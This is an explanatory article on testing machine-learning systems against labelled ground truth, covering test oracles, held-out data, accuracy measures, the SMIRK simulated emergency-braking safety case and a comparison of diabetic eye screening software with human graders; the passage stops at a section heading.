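# Testing machine-learning systems against labelled data: ground truth, automated tests and human oversight in safety assurance

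## What labelled data makes it possible to test

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers feed a training program many inputs (photographs of streets, X-rays, sensor readings from an aircraft), and the program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples. There may be millions of those numbers, and an engineer can learn very little from reading them about what the model will do with the next photograph. Anyone deciding whether the system is safe enough to use therefore relies heavily on tests. Tests are easiest to run and interpret when somebody already knows the right answer.

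A label is the answer recorded for one input, such as "pedestrian here" for a photograph, or "referable disease" for a retinal image that shows disease a specialist should see. The ground truth of a test is the set of answers that the testers treat as correct. Some of these answers may be wrong, because most labels are written by people, who make mistakes. A careful tester therefore also states the reference standard, which is the procedure that produced the answers, such as grading by up to three people.

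In supervised learning, every training input has a label. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance for engineers who work on safety-related systems, describes the training data as pairs of inputs and outputs matched beforehand. Semi-supervised learning combines a small set of labelled inputs with a larger unlabelled set. For example, a hospital might train a system on 500 X-rays that radiologists have read and 50,000 that nobody has read. In both kinds of learning, the task has correct answers, and somebody has recorded them for at least some inputs.

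In unsupervised learning, a program receives only inputs and looks for structure in them, for example by sorting engine vibrations into clusters. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) note in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that the desired outputs may be only implicit in such data. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions in an environment, often a simulated one, and receives a number called a reward after each. The reward measures how well the action turned out by the developers' criteria, but nobody has recorded what the program should have done instead. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network for safety engineers, warns in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* that a reward can leave loopholes. A tester who only adds up rewards may then see a high score for bad behaviour.

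### The test oracle problem

An automated test needs an input and a way to judge the output, and software engineers found the second difficult long before machine learning became common. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. Researchers have worked for decades on generating inputs automatically, with considerable success. They have paid much less attention to judging outputs, which limits how much testing can be automated.

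For some programs the oracle is trivial. If a program squares its input *i*, the output must be *i*², and one line of code can check a million runs. Most software has no such formula, so testers must check results by hand. Machine learning seems even harder to test, because nobody can write down a formula for "this photograph contains a pedestrian". If somebody could, there would be no reason to train a model. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) even claims that machine-learning systems have no defined expected values to compare with the actual ones. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, says the difficulty also arises because many of the algorithms are probabilistic.

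Without labelled data, a tester can build several systems to the same specification, run them all on the same input and treat disagreement as a sign of error. This requires several runs, and separately built systems can share a mistake. A tester can also use a metamorphic relation, which is a known link between the outputs for related inputs. For example, tilting an X-ray by a few degrees should not change the diagnosis. This test catches inconsistent diagnoses but misses a wrong diagnosis that stays the same at every angle.

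Labelled examples address the problem of missing expected values much more directly, and for supervised learning the claim that these values are missing is too strong, because the label is the expected value. The tester runs the model on each labelled input, compares the output with the label and counts the matches and mismatches. This shows whether the model is right on those inputs, but in use it will meet inputs without labels, and extending the results to them is a statistical inference. The Safety Critical Systems Club makes the same point about scores on withheld data, which imply "a statistical, rather than an absolute, measure of correctness". A programmer who finds that a squaring program returns 10 for an input of 3 will fix the bug, but when a tester finds that a model misses one pedestrian in a thousand, somebody has to decide whether that error rate is acceptable.

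The label also has to be right, and Barr and colleagues express this formally. Let *D*(*a*) mean that the test accepts a piece of behaviour *a*, and let *G*(*a*) mean that an imaginary, infallible oracle accepts it. The test is sound if *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*), so that everything it accepts is correct. It is complete if *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*), so that it accepts everything correct. If a grader has recorded "healthy" for a diseased eye, the test is not sound, because it accepts the wrong output "healthy", and not complete, because it rejects the right output "diseased". Barr and colleagues reserve the name "ground truth" for *G*, which they think nobody can know except in trivial cases. Machine-learning engineers use the same name for the recorded answers, and it is easy to forget that these can be wrong.

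### Training, validation and held-out test data

Comparing a model's outputs with labels is informative only if the model has not already been fitted to those labels. A large enough model can reproduce its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones, a failure called overfitting. Developers therefore divide their labelled data into three parts before they start training.

The training program uses the training data to adjust the model. Developers use the validation data to make choices such as how large a model to build, when to stop training, and how confident the model must be before it raises an alarm. The training program never fits the model to the validation cases directly. But if the developers build twenty versions and keep the one with the best validation score, part of that score is luck, and that version will probably do a little worse on fresh cases. This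 is why they also keep a held-out test set, which nobody uses until the model is finished.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) argue in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that the final test data should be hidden from developers altogether. They reason that developers who know a model fails on a particular image can nearly always produce a model that gets that image right, but won't necessarily fix the wider class of failures. They also want the people who collect this data to look for realistic ways of breaking the model. For example, a good final test set might combine fog, ice, rain and a vehicle on the wrong side of the road, which ordinary driving footage will hardly ever show together.

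Documents use conflicting names for the three parts. In machine learning, "validation" means the developers' own frequent checks during training, as Ashmore and colleagues explain, while in software engineering it means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. Hawkins and colleagues call their hidden set "verification data", but the Institution of Engineering and Technology gives that name to data used to fine-tune the model, which is close to the opposite. A reader of a test report does better to ask who had access to the data, and when, than to rely on the names.

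### A worked example

A tester might run a model on 1,000 held-out cases, of which 100 have a positive label (disease present, say) and 900 a negative one, and then sort the results by label and by output. Engineers call the resulting table a confusion matrix.

| | Model flags the case | Model does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label positive | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |
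| Label negative | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts. The last column of the next table gives the same measures for a useless model that never flags anything.

| Measure | Calculation | This model | Model that never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct outputs ÷ all cases | 945 ÷ 1,000 = 94.5% | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% |
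| Sensitivity (or recall) | true positives ÷ all positive labels | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% | 0 ÷ 100 = 0% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ all negative labels | 45 ÷ 900 = 5% | 0 ÷ 900 = 0% |
| Precision | true positives ÷ all flagged cases | 90 ÷ 135 = 66.7% | undefined (nothing flagged) |

The useless model, which never flags anything, scores 90% on accuracy because 90% of the cases are negative, but its sensitivity is zero. Accuracy becomes more misleading as the condition gets rarer. Suppose the 100 positive cases are among 10,000 instead of 1,000, and the real model keeps its sensitivity of 90% and its false positive rate of 5%. It now raises 495 false alarms, and its accuracy is just under 95%, compared with 99% for the useless model. Although the real model has not changed, its precision also falls, to about 15%, because only 90 of the 585 flagged cases are real. Sensitivity and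 false positive rate describe the model's behaviour on each kind of case, while accuracy and precision also depend on the mix of cases in the test set. Readers therefore need to know the mix to interpret accuracy or precision.

Most models produce a score for each case, and the developers choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more of the positive cases but also raises more false alarms. A ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the developers must choose a point on it.

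The table grows when a model has more than two possible outputs. Hawkins and colleagues reproduce results for a model that sorts patients with retinal disease into urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation only. Some errors are much worse than others, since an urgent patient who is only observed may come to serious harm. The table counts each type of error separately, so it allows comparisons that a single accuracy figure would hide. The model put urgent patients into the routine group 13 times, while one of the eight specialists who judged the same cases did so 20 times.

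### Automated tests and human oversight

Once a tester has the counts, they can write a rule such as "sensitivity at least 85% and false positive rate at most 8%", and a script can apply it to every new version of the model. The model in the example passes, but the one that never flags anything fails on sensitivity. Nobody has to check individual cases while the test runs, whereas the need for such manual checking holds back test automation elsewhere in software.

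Most of the labour now comes earlier, when people write the labels. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that companies usually buy labels from outside labelling firms, sometimes at considerable cost. However, they pay only once for each input and can then use its label in many tests. People also have to choose the numbers in the rule, however much data they have. For a cancer-screening system, Hawkins and colleagues would derive the required true and false positive rates from how well human experts do the same task and how much the system's outputs will be checked.

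Human oversight means that people monitor, review or overrule a system's outputs, and have the authority and information to do so. Labelled tests supply much of that information. A radiologist who knows that a tool misses one cancer in ten on cases like her own has a reason to read the unflagged scans as well. Engineers can check whether the missed cases have something in common. Hawkins and colleagues describe a test in which a system fails more often on images with bright sunlight, which might lead the developers to collect more such images. A manager or regulator who must approve or stop the system can point to a measured figure that falls short of a requirement.

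The overseer may still act badly on these figures. Hawkins and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, and want engineers to allow for it when they decide how much safety can depend on a human check. Even if the radiologist knows that the system is wrong on one scan in ten, she cannot tell from that rate whether it is wrong on the scan in front of her.

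### Guidance written for supervised learning

Early guidance on assuring machine learning assumed that labels were available. AMLAS, a six-stage procedure for building a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use), appeared in February 2021 with "a primary focus on off-line supervised learning". Off-line means that training ends before the system goes into use. Hawkins and colleagues justified this focus on the grounds that supervised classification was the main use of machine learning in autonomous systems, and they thought parts of the procedure might also help with reinforcement learning. Most research on testing machine learning also dealt with supervised learning, according to *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*.

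In its January 2022 edition, the Safety Critical Systems Club revised one of its objectives for autonomous systems, on coping with unfamiliar inputs. The objective had referred to "training, test and verification data", which the Club said implied a supervised approach, one that relies on labelled data. It now refers only to inputs inconsistent with "training inputs". Finding a substitute for labelled data is harder than changing the wording. For reinforcement learning, the Club suggests training in one simulated environment and evaluating in another, as a parallel to separate training and verification data. It concedes that this is likely to be expensive and that comparing the results may be difficult.

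The Institution of Engineering and Technology points out, however, that people must classify the data before supervised learning can begin, and that their errors and biases get into the model this way. It counts the absence of such errors as an advantage of unsupervised learning. This is a fair point about training, but it helps much less with testing. The Institution recounts an anecdote about an unsupervised system that was meant to identify fish but sorted the pictures by the fingers holding the fish. To find that out, somebody had to look at pictures and know which ones showed fish. Simulated scenes don't need to be labelled by hand, because whoever generates them already knows what they contain, but the test is then only as realistic as the simulator.

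### Four requirements on test data

A score against labels is trustworthy only if the labels are correct and the test cases are independent of the training, cover the conditions in which people will use the system, and are numerous enough.

Care alone does not guarantee correct labels, because careful people can disagree. The Safety Critical Systems Club gives the example of a person walking beside a bicycle, whom some members of a labelling team might label a pedestrian and others a cyclist. A written rule would at least make them consistent. The procedure for settling disagreements also matters. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which researchers first used the majority vote of three specialists as the label, then had the same specialists resolve their differences by adjudication. The same model's measured errors were 30% lower, in relative terms, with the adjudicated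 labels.

Test data may not be independent of development data even when the two sets share no identical files. If one scan of a patient is in the development data and another is in the test data, the model may do well on the second because it was developed using the first. A model can also rely on a shortcut, a feature that happens to accompany the right answer throughout the developers' data but not elsewhere. Test cases from the same source will contain the same shortcut and so will not expose it, which is why the Safety Critical Systems Club sees value in an entirely separate data set despite the cost. For more critical systems, Hawkins and colleagues would also have different teams, or even different organisations, carry out development and verification.

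Coverage concerns the operating conditions, the stated range of situations in which people may use the system. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a road-sign reader that must handle 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, and a test set of 1,000 images could include at most 6% of them. They accept that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems, and ask developers to identify the gaps and argue why each is tolerable. They also cite an analysis of a DeepMind model for acute kidney failure with a more obvious gap, since 93.6% of its training patients were male. A test set drawn from the same records would have provided very little evidence of how well the model worked for women.

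The 90% sensitivity in the worked example rests on only 100 positive cases. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 83% to 94%, so the model could have passed even if its true sensitivity is below the 85% in the pass rule. Safety engineers often need to show far lower failure rates. Conventional standards for safety functions that run continuously limit the chance of a dangerous failure to between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per hour, depending on the function. The Institution of Engineering and Technology thinks it unlikely that testing alone can show that an AI system meets these limits.

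## Pedestrian detection for emergency braking: a complete test on labelled images

SMIRK is a car emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Swedish companies and research institutes built it because researchers had no complete, public safety case for a machine-learning component in a vehicle. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes every step from the first hazard to the last test result. A journal published the paper in 2023, and the code and data are also public.

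SMIRK offers a worked method that outsiders can check. Its scores don't show how well today's cars recognise pedestrians, because its detector is YOLOv5s, a small off-the-shelf model with about 7.5 million parameters. RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for the code, warns against ever using it in a real vehicle. The safety case covers only the machine learning and assumes that the rest of the car's development already meets the usual automotive standard.

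SMIRK has a radar and a forward-facing camera. When the radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the detector, which draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian. A second model, the anomaly detector, then checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is on the ground. If the object passes all these checks, the car brakes at full power.

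### From a hazard to a measurable requirement

The team followed AMLAS, whose six stages Hawkins and colleagues designed to run alongside the development of the whole system:

1. Scoping: engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements depend on the learned model.
2. Requirements: they turn these into requirements that a test of the model can check.
3. Data: they specify, collect and check the data for training and testing.
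4. Learning: developers train the model and test it themselves.
5. Verification: other people test it on data that had no influence on training.
6. Deployment: engineers put the model into the system and test the whole.

Each stage ends with a written argument. These arguments and 34 pieces of evidence, including documents and data sets, make up the safety case. Borg and colleagues believe theirs was the first complete application of AMLAS by anyone other than its creators. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) report in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* that engineers have since used the method in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

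A hazard workshop identified two ways SMIRK could hurt somebody. It could miss a pedestrian, which may well be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, such as a traffic cone. The team called this ghost braking. It can also be fatal, and the driver can do nothing to prevent it.

One system safety requirement covers both hazards. SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team turned the "if" into a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports a collision less than four seconds away, and the "only if" into a requirement to reject false positives that do not resemble the training data.

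The requirement to "identify pedestrians" needs a pass mark before anyone can test a model against it, so the team set numerical thresholds. The detector had to be right 93% of the time for pedestrians within 80 m, and miss at most 7% of those within 50 m. False positives could occur in at most one image in a thousand. The team counted these per image because a false positive rate needs a count of true negatives, and there is no clear way to count them when every patch of empty road where the model draws no box is, in a sense, a true negative. Further requirements covered repeated misses, the accuracy of the pedestrian's position, and speed.

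The 93% came from a worked example in AMLAS, and the team checked that it was feasible for SMIRK. Many of the other requirements follow *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), which sets requirements for detecting people at crossings. Borrowing requirements is reasonable for a demonstrator, but it does not connect 93% to any number of accidents that society has agreed to tolerate. A car maker would have to justify that connection.

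The model also had to work for pedestrians of any size or appearance, in any upright pose. The requirements on size and appearance were missing from the first draft and were added as a result of a formal inspection, in which reviewers from the participating organisations read the document separately and then met to compare their findings.

All of this applies only within SMIRK's operating conditions, which the team deliberately kept narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a straightforward rural road with clear lane markings, under an overhead sun, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

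### From the requirement to the data

The team then worked out what the data must contain for the model to meet these requirements and for a test to show whether it does. It sorted its rules for the data under four properties that Ashmore and colleagues had proposed.

| Property | Examples of SMIRK's rules |
|---|---|
| Relevant | Every image shows a road from a vehicle, in the format of the car's own camera. An image with pedestrians contains exactly one. |
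| Complete | The images cover all types of pedestrian in the operating conditions, all viewing angles of an upright person, distances from 10 to 100 m, speeds from standing still to 15 km/h, and partial views. |
| Balanced | The mix of pedestrians is fair with respect to gender and age. There are images both with and without pedestrians. |
| Accurate | Each box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would. Every pedestrian has a correct label. |

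Borg and colleagues took most of these rules from Gauerhof's team but removed the word "sufficient" from the rules on completeness. People can argue at length about what range is sufficient, but a script can check whether distances run from 10 to 100 m.

They also recorded which rules support each requirement. For example, SMIRK has to locate a pedestrian to within 50 cm, which depends on the three rules about accurate boxes and the one about distances. If the labelled boxes were loose, a tester could not tell an error by the model from an error in the label. The limit on missed pedestrians depends on the rule about covering all types of pedestrian, since a low miss rate for men in suits would be weak evidence that the model detects children.

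### Simulated scenes and their labels

The team generated all its images in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial simulator. It used the eight suitable human figures in the simulator's catalogue and ran each through 616 scenarios. In 560 of these, the figure crosses the road from the left or the right, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten starting distances. In the other 56, it moves along the road, towards the car or away from it. This gives 4,928 scenarios for the eight figures. Another 100 scenarios show a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossing the road. The images are publicly available in RISE's *SMIRK Dataset*.

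The simulator saves ten images per second. With each image, it saves another that marks exactly which pixels belong to the pedestrian. A script converts the marked pixels into a box.

The scripts cover conditions systematically by working through a grid, but the grid has to contain the right values. The rules call for stationary pedestrians, yet the slowest pedestrian in the 4,928 scenarios moves at 1 m/s. Stationary pedestrians appear only in a few of the later braking tests.

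The team ran automated checks for mistakes in the finished data, such as boxes that extend beyond the image or colours that would suggest a night scene. They also compared the mix of pedestrian figures with Swedish accident statistics. Adult men account for 57% of the deaths in those statistics but half of the SMIRK data, because the team raised the share of women for fairness.

All the pictures of one simulated figure look much alike, so a random split would have put near-copies of the training images into the test set. The team therefore divided the data by figure:

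| Data set | Human figures | Other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development (training and validation) | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

No figure from the development data appears in the verification data, and the child appears in neither of the first two sets. Within the development data, all images from the same video went into the same set, either training or validation.

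Engineers from Infotiv led the verification. They had not helped build the model, which another company, Semcon, developed with support from RISE. But they belonged to the same research project, and two people from Infotiv are among the paper's authors, so they were less independent than an outside regulator would be.

### When a predicted box counts as correct

The box a model predicts around a pedestrian hardly ever matches the labelled box exactly, so testers measure how closely the two match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes do not overlap.

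Suppose the labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, with an area of 4,000 pixels. The model predicts a box of the same size, but 10 pixels too far right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With an error of 20 pixels, the boxes share 2,000 pixels and cover 6,000, and the IoU falls to 0.33.

The SMIRK team set the cut-off at 0.5, so the first prediction is a true positive and the second is a false positive, even though half of the labelled box lies inside it. Borg and colleagues found that newcomers struggled with this, and they recommend training for anyone who reads such results. A false positive in the image test is not necessarily ghost braking, because a car that brakes for a badly placed box around a real pedestrian has done the right thing. The paper defines a false negative as a pedestrian for whom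 the model predicts no box at all. However, the true positives and false negatives in the results add up exactly to the number of labelled pedestrians, so badly placed boxes seem to have counted as false negatives too.

Even the simulator's labels can be awkward. In one image that Borg and colleagues show, the model's box looks quite sensible, but its IoU with the labelled box is only 0.3. The labelled box is correct according to the rules but much taller, probably because it had to include a single pixel of the pedestrian below the visible arm.

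The team set the model's confidence threshold at 0.448, on a scale from 0 to 1, because this value gave one false positive per thousand images on a validation set of 27,843. That rate is the maximum allowed, so the threshold left no room for the model to do worse on figures and shapes absent from its training data. Borg and colleagues nevertheless describe the threshold as including a safety margin.

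### Results against the requirements

The verification set contained 208,884 images. The next table gives the results for the pedestrian detector alone and for the pedestrian detector followed by the anomaly detector, which can overrule it.

| Requirement | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% correct within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
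| False positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | **0.21%** | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences within 80 m | 0.13% | **2.3%** |

The figures in bold miss the requirement. SMIRK easily met the two requirements that are not in the table. The largest position error was 12.8 cm (limit 50 cm), and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds (limit 100 milliseconds).

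The 96.1% understates how well the detector did, because the team divided by all images within 80 m, including those with no pedestrian. A flawless detector would have scored 96.3%. Sensitivity was 99.9% for the detector alone and 98.0% with the anomaly detector.

The detector alone produced 330 false positives within 80 m. About half were pyramids and half were badly placed boxes around the child. This is twice the limit, and the rate on the internal test set was four times the limit. Borg and colleagues report the failure and treat it as a reason to include the anomaly detector, which brings the rate well below 0.1%.

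Borg and colleagues say much less about repeated misses. The written requirement allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss, but the team tested against a limit of 3%. The complete system's rate is 2.3%, so it passes the test but fails the written requirement. They conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. As the requirements are written, neither version does, because the detector alone has too many false positives and the complete system has too many repeated misses. Readers can discover this only because the requirements and the counts are both public.

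### Results for separate slices

An average over 200,000 images can hide a group for which the model works badly. The team therefore chose eight slices of the verification data in advance, some for technical reasons and some for fairness, and reported each separately. The percentages below are sensitivities calculated from the published counts.

| Slice | Labelled pedestrians | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
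|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202,712 | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Near (under 50 m) | 86,856 | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Far (50 to 80 m) | 65,330 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Running (3 m/s or more) | 56,846 | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Walking | 145,866 | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| Occluded | 1,031 | 84.0% | 78.1% |
| Male | 67,609 | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Female | 67,569 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Child | 67,534 | 93.9% | 93.6% |

The score for the child slice is low mostly because of distance, which that score alone does not show. Borg and colleagues split the slice by distance and found that the complete system detected 99.4% of the images of the child within 80 m but only 76% of those further away, where a child is just a few pixels high. SMIRK does not have to detect anyone beyond 80 m. (The paper defines the far slice as everything from 50 m, but its counts fit only the range up to 80 m.)

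Occlusion is a more worrying weakness. In most test sets, an occluded pedestrian stands behind something, such as a parked car. SMIRK's road has no such objects, so the occlusion slice consists of people at the edge of the picture, entering or leaving the camera's view. The detector missed 165 of them. It also missed 165 pedestrians in the whole of the near slice, so apparently every pedestrian it missed at close range was at the edge of the picture. Emergency braking exists for cases like a person stepping into view close to the car. The miss rate in the occlusion slice was 16%, or 22% with the anomaly detector, although the limit for pedestrians within 50 m is 7%. Borg and colleagues record the weakness in their log of known errors and call it expected, since occlusion is a familiar difficulty in object detection. They still count the robustness requirements as fulfilled.

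The comparison between men and women is limited because the male slice contains only the construction worker and the female slice only the woman in business clothes. Any difference between them could be due to clothing, build or posture rather than sex.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs in use

SMIRK's anomaly detector does not need labels, so it can work while the car is driving. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers (here 1,024) and then rebuilds the image from them. The team trained it on the same images as the pedestrian detector. It rebuilds similar images fairly accurately but usually does worse on unfamiliar ones. If the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object and leaves the braking to the driver.

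The team first fed the autoencoder the whole camera image. This showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a small cone changed the total reconstruction error too little. The team then used only the part of the image around the predicted box, stretched to the proportions of an average pedestrian. The autoencoder still could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, probably because the training data contained few close-up images. SMIRK therefore switches the autoencoder off for objects less than 10 m away, which leaves it without this protection against ghost braking at that range.

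Because the test sets are labelled, the false positives that the anomaly detector removes can be compared with the correct detections it loses. On the internal test data, within 80 m, it removed 431 false positives and lost only 20 correct detections. On the verification data, however, it removed 307 false positives and lost 2,762 correct detections.

Nearly all of this loss concerns one figure, the construction worker. The detector alone missed this figure in 54 images, and adding the anomaly detector raised the number to 2,600. This may be because nobody in the training data wore work clothes. The log of known errors covers occlusion and distant children but not this problem, although a car is quite likely to meet road workers. SMIRK also permanently treats an object as an anomaly after rejecting it once, so a single mistaken rejection could stop the car from braking for that person at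 all.

Accepting more misses in return for fewer false alarms may still be right. According to the team's analysis, a driver can make up for a missed pedestrian but cannot do anything about ghost braking. This argument depends on the driver paying attention, which none of these tests measured.

### Testing the brakes

Good results on single images do not guarantee that the car stops in time, so the team ran the whole system in the simulator for the last set of tests. They varied the pedestrian's appearance, speed, angle and position, as well as the car's speed. They selected 25 scenarios from the 2,430 possible combinations with a pedestrian and added 13 scenarios with other shapes. They then repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values.

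The random changes do not create an oracle problem, because the simulator can determine whether the car would hit the pedestrian without emergency braking, and therefore whether it should brake. The car should never brake for the other shapes.

SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians, and it never braked for a shape. Two scenarios still ended in a collision because the car had too little distance left to stop, even though the detector worked. In one, the pedestrian started 15 m away, and the car had slowed from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s when it hit them. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car hit them at almost its original speed of 16 m/s.

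Six figures and five angles alone make 30 pairs, so the 25 scenarios cannot cover every pair of values (a child with a fast car, for example), although Borg and colleagues say they do. The worst collision happened in the only scenario where a pedestrian moves straight towards the car. The car braked for the construction worker in all four of his scenarios. Without the labelled images, the team would have had no sign of the problem with the anomaly detector.

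### What simulated labels leave unproved

The simulator gave the team almost perfectly accurate labels for hundreds of thousands of images, at very little cost per image. It also let them place a child in front of a moving car, which would be too dangerous on a real road. Few methods are better for checking whether a model meets its requirements within a stated set of conditions.

However, the verification set provides less evidence than its size suggests. It contains more than 200,000 images but only three people, and a thousand more images of the same construction worker would reveal little about other construction workers. This matters a great deal for any claim that failures are rare.

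The images also contain little besides the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues note that hardly anything varies in their scenes apart from the clouds, and that an object appears only if somebody has scripted it. They therefore measured the false positive rate on only a few geometric shapes, not on dogs, litter bins or life-size advertisements. The radar is simplified too, as all the human figures return the same signal. In earlier work, members of the team ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results. Borg and colleagues expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to a real car, but the work on data and deployment to change the most.

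The operating conditions exclude many other situations that real drivers meet. In *PCICF*, Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) repeat an example from ISO 21448, a safety standard the SMIRK team also followed: a detector might ignore a skateboarder because skateboarders move faster than the pedestrians in its training data. They also consider the SMIRK data unrepresentative of city junctions, because only one person ever crosses.

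Gu and colleagues therefore extended it into MoreSMIRK, a set of 104 crossing patterns with up to three people coming from each side. Their program detects pedestrians in a video, converts their movements into a pattern that looks like a barcode, and searches MoreSMIRK for the closest match. They tested it on more than 150 real crossing videos from Canada, which people had annotated by hand, and report that it can classify crossings even when groups merge or split up. The test used footage of real streets, but it evaluated a program that describes crossings. There is no comparable result for SMIRK's own detector and brakes.

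## Diabetic eye screening: eight commercial systems compared with human graders

The SMIRK team could take its labels from a simulator, but in medicine people have to produce them. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on photographs from more than 200,000 visits to a London eye screening service and compared the outputs with the grades that the service's staff had recorded.

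Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is a leading cause of blindness among people of working age. Early treatment can save sight, so the National Health Service (NHS) in England invites people with diabetes to a screening visit every year or two. Its graders read over 12 million photographs a year. Scotland has used a rules-based program for part of its grading since 2011, according to *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* by Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues.

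Rudnicka and colleagues would limit the software to a first check of the photographs from each visit. Graders would then read only the visits it flags. A false alarm therefore takes up a grader's time but does not send a healthy person to hospital. A miss is more serious, because nobody looks at the photographs and the patient's next invitation comes a year or two later.

### How the graders produced the ground truth

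At each visit, staff widen the patient's pupils with drops and take at least two photographs of each eye. One is centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the macula, which provides sharp central vision. The reference standard then has four steps:

1. A primary grader examines the photographs and records a grade.
2. If the primary grader finds any retinopathy, a more experienced grader examines the photographs too. The same happens for 10% of the visits in which the primary grader finds none.
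3. A third grader may arbitrate, as the government requires in *Diabetic eye screening pathway requirements*.
4. The final grade in the worse eye becomes the label for the whole visit.

Each label applies to a whole visit, so all the rates below are shares of visits, not of eyes or photographs. Each grade combines a number for retinopathy (R) with one for disease of the macula (M). The next table shows how often each grade occurred among the 201,438 visits with complete records.

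| Final grade | Meaning | Visits | Referable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0M0 | No visible disease | 131,669 | No |
| R1M0 | Mild retinopathy | 39,668 | No |
| R1M1 | Mild retinopathy with disease of the macula | 18,620 | Yes |
| R2 | Moderate to severe retinopathy | 3,881 | Yes |
| R3 | Proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage | 1,978 | Yes |
| U | Photographs too poor to grade | 5,622 | Counted separately |

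Three quarters of the 24,479 referable visits were graded R1M1, the mildest kind of referable disease. A system's overall sensitivity therefore mostly reflects how well it detects that grade, and readers need the separate figures for R2 and R3 to see how well it detects disease in the patients in most danger.

The graders also had information that the software did not receive, including the patient's age and the result of an eyesight test. They must look for a cause when a patient's eyesight is poor, so information that was not in the photographs may have helped them find some disease.

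### Misses that nobody reviewed

If a primary grader overlooks a small haemorrhage and records no disease, there is a 90% chance that nobody will look at the photographs again, in which case "no disease" becomes the label. The test then counts a false positive if a system correctly flags the visit, and a true negative if a system also misses the haemorrhage. It also scores the primary grader as correct, because it is comparing the grader's answer with itself.

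The opposite mistake is usually corrected, because a second person checks every visit in which the primary grader reports disease. Most errors in this ground truth are therefore cases of missed disease. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that the final grade is not an absolute truth and that the procedure favours primary graders in any comparison with software.

In earlier research cited in the study, human graders missed 11% of cases of mild retinopathy and 2% to 4% of referable cases. If the 11% also applied in London, roughly 4,000 of the visits labelled "no disease", or about 3%, would really show mild retinopathy. That is close to the lowest false positive rate in the study, 4.3%, so some of the false positives from the systems with the lowest rates may be correct detections. Missed disease on this scale cannot explain the highest rate, 61.4%.

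Goatman, Charnley and colleagues (2011) avoided much of this problem in *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, an earlier test on 8,271 visits in South London. They sent a case to arbitration whenever the software and the original grade disagreed. This finds disease that the primary grader missed if the software caught it, but not if both missed it. Arbitrating every disagreement would have been a huge task in the newer study, in which one system alone flagged about 80,000 visits labelled "no disease". But experts could have re-examined a random sample of those visits to estimate how many of the labels were wrong.

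### Testing on data the vendors had not seen

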